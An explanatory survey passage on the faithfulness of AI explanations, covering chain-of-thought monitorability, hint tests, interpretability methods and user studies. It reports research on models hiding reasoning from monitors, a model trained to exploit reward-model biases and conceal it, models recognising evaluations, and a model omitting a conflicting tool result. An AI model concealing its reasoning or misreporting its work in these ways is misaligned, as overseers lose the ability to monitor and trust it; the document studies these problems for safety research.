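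They also warn that a model might learn to avoid contradicting itself by being too cautious, for example by giving explanations too vague to test. They therefore recommend combining consistency training with rewards for being helpful and specific. They accept that consistency training could make models less flexible, and they cite evidence from models built for research that it can increase sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

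Counterfactual tests have a more basic limit, because they can reveal what an answer depends on but not always how the model worked it out. For example, Claude's written explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1. Claude had used a different method, but a reader could still use that explanation to predict its answers to other sums, as long as it adds correctly.

### When the text is part of the computation

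There is a good argument that written reasoning is often part of the computation that produces the answer. An ordinary transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text it produces, which limits how many steps it can take in a row without writing anything. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as people use paper for long division.

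Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that thinking out loud makes models more capable and moves more of the relevant computation into language. This is part of their case for reading chains of thought. They are more doubtful about reasoning that models write only when prompted, because training pushes such text, like any other output, to look helpful and harmless.

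Du and colleagues cite two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. This would also help explain the failures in hint tests. A model needs no written steps to copy a professor's answer, so it can leave no trace of the copying in the text. But it may be unable to plan a complicated task without writing down some of the plan.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, the text may not mean what it seems to mean. Mosh Levy and colleagues suggest treating a chain of thought as stored working rather than as a message to a reader. Such notes can be useful to the model while leaving out whatever it doesn't need to record. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can also hide information in text that looks ordinary to a human reader, though this work doesn't show that models usually do so.

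For some problems, researchers can guarantee that the written steps produce the answer. In a method that Young attributes to Lyu and colleagues, the language model translates a question into a short program, and ordinary software runs it. Anyone can then follow exactly how the program got its result. But the guarantee doesn't cover the translation, where the model might misread the question or choose a formula for reasons it doesn't give. Many questions, such as whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut, are also hard to turn into programs.

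### What a missing hint says about the other steps

A chain of thought that fails a hint test may still be partly accurate. The model could use the hint to choose which answer to try first, then actually work through the steps that seem to support it. Its account would be incomplete because it omits the hint, but the steps it describes may have contributed to the answer in the way they appear to.

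Suppose a student sees a leaked answer of 12 to a geometry problem and then finds a valid proof that the answer is 12. The student may have needed every line of the proof to complete it, and has concealed only that they knew the answer in advance. This matters little to someone checking whether 12 is right, but a great deal to a teacher who wants to know whether the student could have solved the problem without the leak.

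The type of hint matters. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so a chain of thought that supported one of those answers must have contained a false step or a gap, though possibly only one, assuming the answer key was right. A correct hint need not introduce any mistake. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. One possible reason is that the helpful hints matched answers the model had reached on its own, so there was less reason to mention them.

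Omissions are more serious when a question has no provable answer. In a borderline refund case, there may be good arguments on both sides, and every fact a model cites may be true. If the model chose a side because of the decisions recorded in earlier cases, as some of the models that Yao and colleagues tested often did, an explanation that lists only those facts would omit the reason the customer could challenge.

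Written reasoning can be useful evidence even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective at detecting misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and outputs. One sentence about cheating on a test may be enough for a monitor, even if the reasoning leaves out much of the computation. But the absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

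### Longer reasoning without writing

The argument from necessity gets weaker as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. The most direct recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, which studies how well models perform without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. A model that is good at both could solve a problem without using its chain of thought and write something else there.

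They found that models were better at reasoning without writing if they had lower perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls the ability to reason without writing and the ability to control the chain of thought imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

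If this is right, the problem is difficult to avoid, because pretraining is designed to lower perplexity. A developer could avoid rewarding models for tidy-looking reasoning and still end up with a model that needs to write down less of its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence that this reduced need is strongly correlated with lower perplexity. A correlation across models can't by itself show that perplexity is the cause, since models with lower perplexity tend to be newer and to differ in other ways.

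Architecture could weaken the argument more directly. draganover mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps before it writes anything. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's documentation, Astra can do much more without a chain of thought than its predecessor Sol, and has much better control over what it writes. The commentary adds that OpenAI attributes this to greater capability, not to the change in architecture.

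The UK AI Security Institute likewise reports signs in its own testing that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Most of the hint and counterfactual tests used older or smaller models, so their scores may not apply to the strongest current ones. If readers knew how long a task each new model can complete without writing out its reasoning, they could give more weight to the reasoning on much longer tasks, where the model probably needed it, than on tasks it could have done silently. draganover wants all the leading companies to publish such figures alongside their models' perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

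## What do a network's internal states reveal about its explanations?

Hint tests and changed questions can expose a misleading explanation, but they often don't show how the network reached its answer. Researchers with access to a network's weights and activations can compare an explanation with the computation itself. The simplest way to do this doesn't require understanding the computation.

### Scrambling the weights

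If a heat map describes what a network learned, replacing the network's weights with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several popular heat-map methods this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized one layer after another, starting from the output, and redrew the map each time.

Gradient maps, which show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, looked quite different after scrambling. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same even when the whole network was random. Adebayo and colleagues found these maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training. A clear outline of a bird can look like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird" even though an edge detector could draw it without using the network at all.

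Some methods multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness, and their results were harder to interpret. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 5 and 4, and the trained network's gradients are 2, −1, 3 and −2. The map is then 0, 0, 15 and −8. If a scrambled network has gradients of −1, 2, −2 and 3, its map is 0, 0, −10 and 12, which reverses which pixel supports the answer and which counts against it. But if the maps show only the size of each number, without its sign, both highlight the same two pixels because the other two are black.

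Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same heat map as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat in this test but still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

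Later work made the verdict on particular methods less certain. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to scrambling. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. When a picture contains only one object, a good map can look much like a mere outline. The study used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test because its maps highlighted the object each network had to name.

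The original test is still in use, and it can rule out a bad method, but it can't show that a map is right. A method that turned the weights into meaningless specks would pass, because the specks would change with the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) went too far when it applied the test to a new image network, found that scrambling the weights changed the maps, and took this as a sign that they show what the model sees.

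### Moving activations from one run to another

Researchers can test more specific claims with activation patching, in which they copy some activations from one run of a network into another and see how the output changes. Nikankin and colleagues used this method to find the parts of a language model that matter for arithmetic.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used the same operation to test a complete explanation. They wrote the explanation as a small algorithm and proposed where the network stores each intermediate result. The algorithm then predicts what should happen when they swap that result between two runs, which they call an interchange intervention.

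One of their examples is a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose someone claims that it adds a and b first, then adds c. If the claim is right, a network given 1, 2 and 3 should compute 1 + 2 = 3 and then 3 + 3 = 6. Given 4, 5 and 6, it should first compute 4 + 5 = 9. If researchers copy the activations that supposedly hold a + b from the second run into the first, the network should then answer 9 + 3 = 12.

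An answer of 12 would support the claim, but a different method could produce it too. If the activations held b + c instead, the network would add 5 + 6 = 11 to the 1 from the first run, which is also 12. Changing the second input to 4, 5 and 9 would distinguish the two methods.

| What the moved activations hold | Answer if the second input is 4, 5, 6 | Answer if the second input is 4, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
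| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so researchers have to test a sample in larger problems.

This is stronger evidence than showing that a classifier can read information from the activations, as Zhang and Ashley did with legal factors. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which a classifier finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. Feature attribution measures effects, but it reduces each part of the network to a single score. It might show that certain activations affect the adding network's output without showing that they hold a + b.

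The method also works on networks whose internal workings nobody designed. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge how pairs of sentences are related, for example whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT got 88% right, while an older type of network got 46%. Swapping activations showed that BERT partly followed a logical algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results. The older network showed no such structure.

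### Scoring a partial match

Few explanations of a real network would survive every swap, so researchers usually report the share that come out as predicted:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts ÷ all swaps tested

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that takes two true-or-false inputs and answers correctly for all four combinations. The algorithm proposed to explain it has two intermediate results, and each can be swapped across 16 ordered pairs of these combinations, which makes 32 swaps. The network's and algorithm's outputs differ on six of them, so the network scores 26 ÷ 32 = 81.25%, which means it doesn't quite reach its correct answers in the proposed way.

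*PLOT* (2026) still applies the measure to proposed matches between parts of a network and steps of an algorithm. But *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which swaps to test, and that choice can greatly affect the score. Suppose the algorithm predicts that only 10 of 100 swaps should change the answer. Swapping activations that the network never uses would leave every answer unchanged and still score 90%.

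Researchers also have to decide what to swap. A network might store the inner sum as a combination of many units rather than in any single one, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the method to swap such combinations. This lets researchers find more of what a network does, but also gives them more ways to find a match.

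### When several explanations pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can pass tests of this kind. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true but not both, or it could check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" holds.

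The network was small enough for an exhaustive search. The researchers found 85 parts of it that could each do the whole task with everything else removed. The units in each part could be read as logical steps in about 536 consistent ways on average, or 45,543 in total. The researchers then started from two algorithms instead and found 159 places in the network where every swap matched, including matches for both algorithms.

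The same activations can support different readings. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when neither of two inputs is true, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. If we count 1 or more as "yes", the unit detects whether at least one input is true, but if we count only 2 as "yes", it detects whether both are.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve the ambiguity either, and Méloux and colleagues ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected just because it involves one more unit.

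Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations, which makes the totals look more alarming than they are for most users. A person refused a loan wants to know whether their age affected the decision. If every explanation that passes the tests includes age as a factor, the person can ignore differences over which units carried out the computation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar argument, that explanations are good enough if they let people predict and control a network. They compare this with physics, where two formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

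That reply doesn't help someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to meet several criteria. They accept that language models may not have the same problem, but think someone needs to show why not. They still found 3,209 workable parts in just the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones.

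Denis Sutter and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need a map that translates activations into the algorithm's intermediate results. Most studies use simple linear maps, but the theory allows any kind. They proved that a map of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm, under fairly mild assumptions. They even got a perfect matching score for language models with random weights, on a grammatical task those models couldn't do.

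A complicated map can do the computing itself. If the activations still contain a, b and c separately, the map can add a and b, swap the result and translate it back, even though the network never added them. Limiting researchers to simple maps avoids this problem but assumes that networks store information in simple ways. Scrambling the weights would also be a useful control. If the same search works equally well on a random network, the match probably reflects the map more than what the network learned.

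### Networks with a known method

Researchers can check their methods more directly on a network whose workings they already know. David Lindner and colleagues built Tracr (2023), which converts a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. If the program counts how often each letter appears, researchers know which part of the transformer does the counting and can see whether a method finds it. However, these weights are quite different from those produced by ordinary training, so a method might work on Tracr's networks but fail on networks trained in the ordinary way.

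InterpBench, by Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024), tries to fix this by training the networks. The training rewards a network when interchange interventions have the effects that a chosen algorithm predicts, and discourages other parts of the network from affecting the output. The resulting weights are more realistic, and researchers still know which algorithm the network is meant to implement. But this training pushes the networks toward a tidy structure, and ordinary language models aren't trained that way.

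A similar approach can test whether language models describe themselves accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly generated weights, then asked the models what those weights were. Suppose the training makes a model give natural light a weight of 0.6 and quiet a weight of 0.2 when choosing between flats. A flat that scores 9 for light and 3 for quiet gets 5.4 + 0.6 = 6, and one that scores 5 and 9 gets 3 + 1.8 = 4.8, so the model should choose the brighter one. If it then reports that quiet has the larger weight, its explanation is wrong.

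The models reported their weights fairly accurately, although they had seen only choices in training. Further training on correct reports improved their accuracy, including for decisions the researchers hadn't trained them to make. This is encouraging because the weights were random, so a model couldn't do well by repeating what people usually say about flats. But a correct list of weights doesn't show how the model combines them.

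In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to answer three kinds of question about their internals: what a feature represents, how the output would change if someone swapped certain activations, and which words in the input affected the answer. They used other interpretability methods to produce the correct answers for training. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of the same kinds with some success. A model was generally better than other models at explaining its own internals, even when the others were more capable.

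This suggests that models have some useful access to their own computations, beyond what they could guess from general knowledge. But the quality of the explanations depends on the methods that supply the training answers. Researchers can measure the effect of a swap, so it makes a good training target. Describing what a feature represents takes more interpretation, and a model trained on mistaken descriptions would learn to repeat them.

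### Turning activations into text

Other tools use a separate model to describe activations in words. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, such as what instruction that other model received. The training requires examples with answers, which researchers can supply only for some kinds of information.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for answers by training two copies of the model they want to study. One copy turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. The other sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately, on the theory that the text must then contain much of the same information. They measure success by comparing the error with that of always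 guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of guessing the average

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, 3 and 1, and the average activation is 1 and 1. Guessing the average gives a squared error of 4. If the second copy rebuilds the activation as 2.5 and 1.5, the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.875. The tools in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8 on Claude models.

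The two copies could have developed a private code that allows good reconstruction whatever the text appears to say, for instance by using the order of the paragraphs to carry information. But when the researchers paraphrased the text, shuffled its points or translated it into French, the score fell only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were connected to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and a description of its activations at the end of that line referred to a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. The model dropped the rabbit about half the time, usually ending the couplet with "mouse" or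 "house" instead.

In another test, the user asked for an odd number, while a line of code in the prompt rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, odd answers became more common. The edit did not add the desired answer to the description, so this test gives better evidence than the rhyme did that the description had captured a reason for the model's choice.

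### Finding what a model left out

These tools are most useful when a model's own account is incomplete. In one example, a user told Claude Opus 4.6 to run code to solve an arithmetic problem. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would have assumed that the tool had returned 491. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the earlier answer influenced the final one more than the tool's result did.

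Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. They checked descriptions at 50 random points in each response. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses had at least one description that referred to being tested, and in seven of these evaluations the model never wrote about being tested. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions, where the two flagged conversations were about designing evaluations. The measure missed some cases. In a test involving blackmail, the model wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions mentioned it, apparently because 50 points are a tiny part of a long response.

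These descriptions often include false details, which is their main weakness. They may quote a line or name a historical source that doesn't appear in the text. Such errors did not become noticeably rarer during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby words. But the researchers could check only claims about the text the model was reading. When a description refers to what the model intends or suspects, nobody can look up the right answer, and the error rate may be quite different.

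One of their experiments avoids this problem by using a model whose hidden behaviour was already known. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score models during training. They then taught the model to exploit many of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents different sets of tools and asked them to find the cause of the odd behaviour.

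Agents with the new tool sometimes succeeded without seeing any of the model's training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. In a typical success, an agent got the model to suggest chocolate and found descriptions of the model's activations that referred to known biases in reward models. The result depended on which layer the agents examined, because descriptions of a later layer mentioned particular biases but not their common cause. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented study, the search worked well enough that the new tool didn't help.

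### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from activations

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's activations to judge whether its chain of thought is faithful. The method relies on the Jacobian lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The lens estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect what the model later writes, then uses that estimate to translate the activations into words.

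Wang and colleagues divided each chain of thought into five stages and applied the lens to many layers at each stage. They compared faithful and unfaithful answers to the same questions to find words that distinguished the two. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were more strongly represented in the faithful answers. A simple classifier then used where these words appeared, how strongly, and how they changed from one stage or layer to the next.

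The classifier's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful examples. In one collection, 87.5% of the examples were unfaithful, so a program that called everything unfaithful would have an ordinary accuracy of 87.5% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Averaged over five collections, the method scored 74.9% with activations from a small Qwen model and 73.7% with those from a small Llama model. The best alternatives scored 65.5% and 64.4%. Language models that judged the text alone averaged 57.5% and 50.2%, but they were also small, and a stronger judge might have done better.

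One reason to doubt that the classifier detects a mismatch between text and computation is that other models wrote most of the chains of thought. The researchers fed the finished text to Qwen and Llama and recorded their activations. Those activations show how Qwen and Llama represent the text as they read it, so they can't show what a different model did while writing it.

The labels are also uncertain. In one collection, a chain of thought counts as faithful if it cites a planted hint as an influence on the answer, so a classifier could score well by detecting mentions of the hint. In the others, experts judged the chains of thought and mostly agreed with one another, but they couldn't see the computation behind the text. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise reasoning that looks unfaithful to experts. Wang and colleagues recommend treating its output as a diagnostic aid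 rather than the true explanation of a model's behaviour.

### Useful tools before full accounts

Some leading research teams have stopped making a complete account of a network their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems.

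Cammarata is more optimistic about full accounts, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers were wrong to think networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units, and that people can now understand most units even in very large models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, the parts of an explanation will be easier to identify, but researchers will still have to find out how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

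On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team described a shift like DeepMind's. The team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, which has proved difficult, but now gives priority to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can do much harder tasks than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch fewer problems. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

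Turning activations into text has proved easier. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this in production, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

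## How do explanations mislead the people who read them?

Most people who use an AI system can't examine its activations, so they have only its answer and explanation to help them decide whether to trust the answer. In experiments, people often do this badly, and an explanation can make them more confident without making their judgments more accurate.

### Four ways to explain a bird

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of visual explanations, each with 50 people recruited online. They compared four kinds of explanation for networks that identify birds. GradCAM draws a heat map for an ordinary network after training, while BagNet is designed to produce heat maps by adding up evidence from small regions of the picture. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree both use prototypes, but ProtoTree follows a decision tree that checks at each branch whether a prototype is present.

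In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct species, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers hid the species names to make people rely on the explanations.

| Explanation | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Right species chosen from four, when the network was right |
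|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Suppose ProtoPNet identifies 80 of 100 birds correctly. At the rates in the table, a user would believe about 59 of the 80 right answers and 11 of the 20 wrong ones. Just over 84% of the answers the user believed would be right, compared with 80% for someone who believed every answer. The user would reject about nine wrong answers, but also about 21 right ones.

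The heat maps helped least when the network was wrong. In those cases, participants chose the right species from four options only 26.4% of the time with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

Kim and colleagues attribute the high level of belief to confirmation bias, and conclude that explanations make people trust even wrong predictions. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, because with the names hidden they would have had no basis for judging. Participants may have expected the network to be right anyway. The results are better evidence that people struggle to tell right predictions from wrong ones than that explanations caused their trust.

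Prototype networks' similarity scores also didn't match people's judgments, even though these photographs, unlike those Hoffmann and colleagues used, were unaltered. Participants' similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores, and no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's scores either.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues' study hid the similarity scores and separated the prototypes by class, although the networks use the scores and compare all the prototypes. It also considers people's detailed ratings of vague qualities unreliable. These criticisms are fair, and the full explanations might have helped an expert more. But Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations partly because pilot participants found them overwhelming. ProtoTree, for example, has 511 decision points and takes up to ten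 steps to reach an answer.

Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they said they would give up explanations only if a system were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Explanations that make bad advice persuasive

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, included a group that saw no explanations, so their study can show more directly whether explanations are persuasive. Participants imagined that they had diabetes and received advice about their insulin dose from a computer. The advice came with a rule, with examples or with no explanation.

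If the computer advised a lower dose on a cold day, the rule would give the temperature at which its advice would have changed. The examples would describe a similar day when the same advice was correct and a much warmer day when different advice was correct.

In the first experiment, 45 people saw the system's advice in 18 situations, then were tested on their understanding of it by predicting its advice in 30 new situations and naming the deciding factor. Rules helped people name the factor, but examples didn't, and neither helped people predict the advice. People who had seen rules felt they understood the system better, but across all participants the correlation between this feeling and how well they predicted the advice was almost zero (−0.007).

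In the second experiment, the system was right only two-thirds of the time. Another 45 people practised with feedback, so they could learn when it made mistakes. Those who saw either kind of explanation then followed its advice more often than those who saw none, including when it was wrong. They didn't make significantly more correct decisions.

The evidence is stronger for examples than for rules. The effect of rules barely reached statistical significance after the researchers excluded one participant who had rarely followed the advice. Accuracy did not clearly fall, so the additional advice people followed probably included both good and bad. The system was an invented set of rules, not a network, and the participants were not patients. But the study shows that examples can persuade people without helping them predict what a system will do.

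### Judging the fairness of a comparison that never happened

Explaining a decision by describing a similar case can also make it seem less fair. For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues invented automated decisions about matters such as loans, promotions and car insurance, all unfavourable to the person concerned. In one, a driver called Sarah is refused the cheapest insurance, and the explanation describes Claire, a driver with a similar record who had an accident the following year.

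An explanation of a decision can cite a similar case, list how much each factor counted, describe changes that would have altered the decision, or give statistics about people in the same group. When 65 people compared all four explanations of the same decision, they tended to rate the process as less fair when the explanation cited a similar case, especially compared with the one describing changes. But in a larger study, 325 people each saw only one kind of explanation or none, and the kind they saw made little difference. Someone refused a loan will often get only one explanation, so the larger study may be the better guide.

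Some of the 19 people interviewed objected to judging one person by another's behaviour, because their circumstances might have differed. This helps explain why similar cases can seem unfair in one study and persuasive in another. In the insulin study, the examples showed that the advice had worked before, while Claire's accident was a reason to charge Sarah more.

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) had 160 people each rate the fairness of six real predictions from a logistic regression about whether defendants would reoffend. The outcomes of similar people contradicted the model's prediction in 16% of test cases and were almost evenly split in 24%.

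Participants rated predictions as less fair when changing only the defendant's race would have changed the prediction. Explanations about the individual defendant widened this gap more than general explanations of the model did, although the effect was only marginally significant for explanations that showed similar cases (p = 0.07). The race-dependent predictions were close calls, so the similar cases gave them little support. One participant objected that "only a little over 50% reoffended".

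The examples were useful here because they were unconvincing, which helped people see that a prediction was weak. An explanation stating that the prediction would change with the defendant's race exposed the problem more directly, but it lowered ratings only among people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of the participants considered it fair or were neutral.

The examples also led people to judge the fairness of a comparison the model hadn't made. Some thought it fair to compare a defendant with people who had a similar history, while others doubted that any two people are really identical. Their opinions were thoughtful, but they were about the fairness of the explanation, not of the method that produced the prediction.

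### When more text earns more trust

*Right, No Matter Why* (2023) reports that AI advice about health claims changed people's beliefs about as much with a bad explanation as with none. More plausible explanations were more persuasive on average, but their quality mattered much less than whether people saw AI advice.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' explanations of their answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Each participant saw 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

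The researchers compared people's confidence with the probability each model assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see. To measure how well either separated right answers from wrong ones, they calculated:

discrimination = pairs in which the right answer gets more confidence ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

Confidence can be scored by how often a right answer gets more of it than a wrong one. If a reader gives two right answers 90% and 60%, and two wrong answers 80% and 50%, the right answer gets more confidence in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. Guessing would score about 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.746 and 0.781, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.589 to 0.602. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' mistakes that readers mostly did not get from the explanations.

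Steyvers and colleagues then changed the length and wording of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. A third version gave no reasons, only the answer and a statement of confidence, usually in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with no reasons, and more confident still with long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no reasons.

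People did respond sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that expressed more doubt when the model gave its answer a lower probability. They did this by selecting people's responses to explanations whose wording matched that probability. This brought people's confidence closer to the models' accuracy and made them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It didn't help them answer the multiple-choice questions, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. When participants rejected a model's answer, their replacement was right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

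One possible cause is training on human preferences. If people prefer detailed explanations, models will learn to write them whether or not they help readers spot mistakes. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the model's answer before asking it to explain, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. A chain of thought written before the answer might affect readers differently, particularly if it contains doubts or failed attempts.

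### What people infer from one good answer

People also use a model's answers to guess what else it can do. Someone who teaches calculus can usually do arithmetic, so it is natural to expect the same of a model. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses about questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and revised their estimate.

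For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, a language model trained on the survey could predict the changes from the text of the questions, so people seem to have fairly consistent expectations about which abilities go together.

These expectations matter because people choose what to use a model for. Its accuracy in use is therefore:

accuracy in use = sum of (share of use for each question × 1 if the model answers it correctly, or 0 if not)

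Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second is strictly better because it can also do multivariable calculus, though it can't do simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose users recognize the first model's limits and ask it only arithmetic questions, and it answers all 100 correctly. They see the second model do multivariable calculus, assume it can do all mathematics, and ask it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. It answers only 67% correctly because it fails the single-variable questions.

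Whether this is worse depends on how much harm mistakes do. If they do none, the second model is more useful, with 200 right answers instead of 100. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong one loses three, the first model scores 100 and the second 200 − 300 = −100. In the study, larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes did little harm. When mistakes did a lot of harm, larger models could do worse on the questions people chose for them, because a short interaction had made people overconfident. GPT-4 was among the more capable models of the time, and people who have used AI a lot since then may have learned to guess better.

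### Defining a concept without being able to use it

A good explanation of a concept can lead readers to assume that the explainer can also apply it. We expect a student who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, to recognise one and write one. But in an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't fit it, then correctly identified the word as not rhyming.

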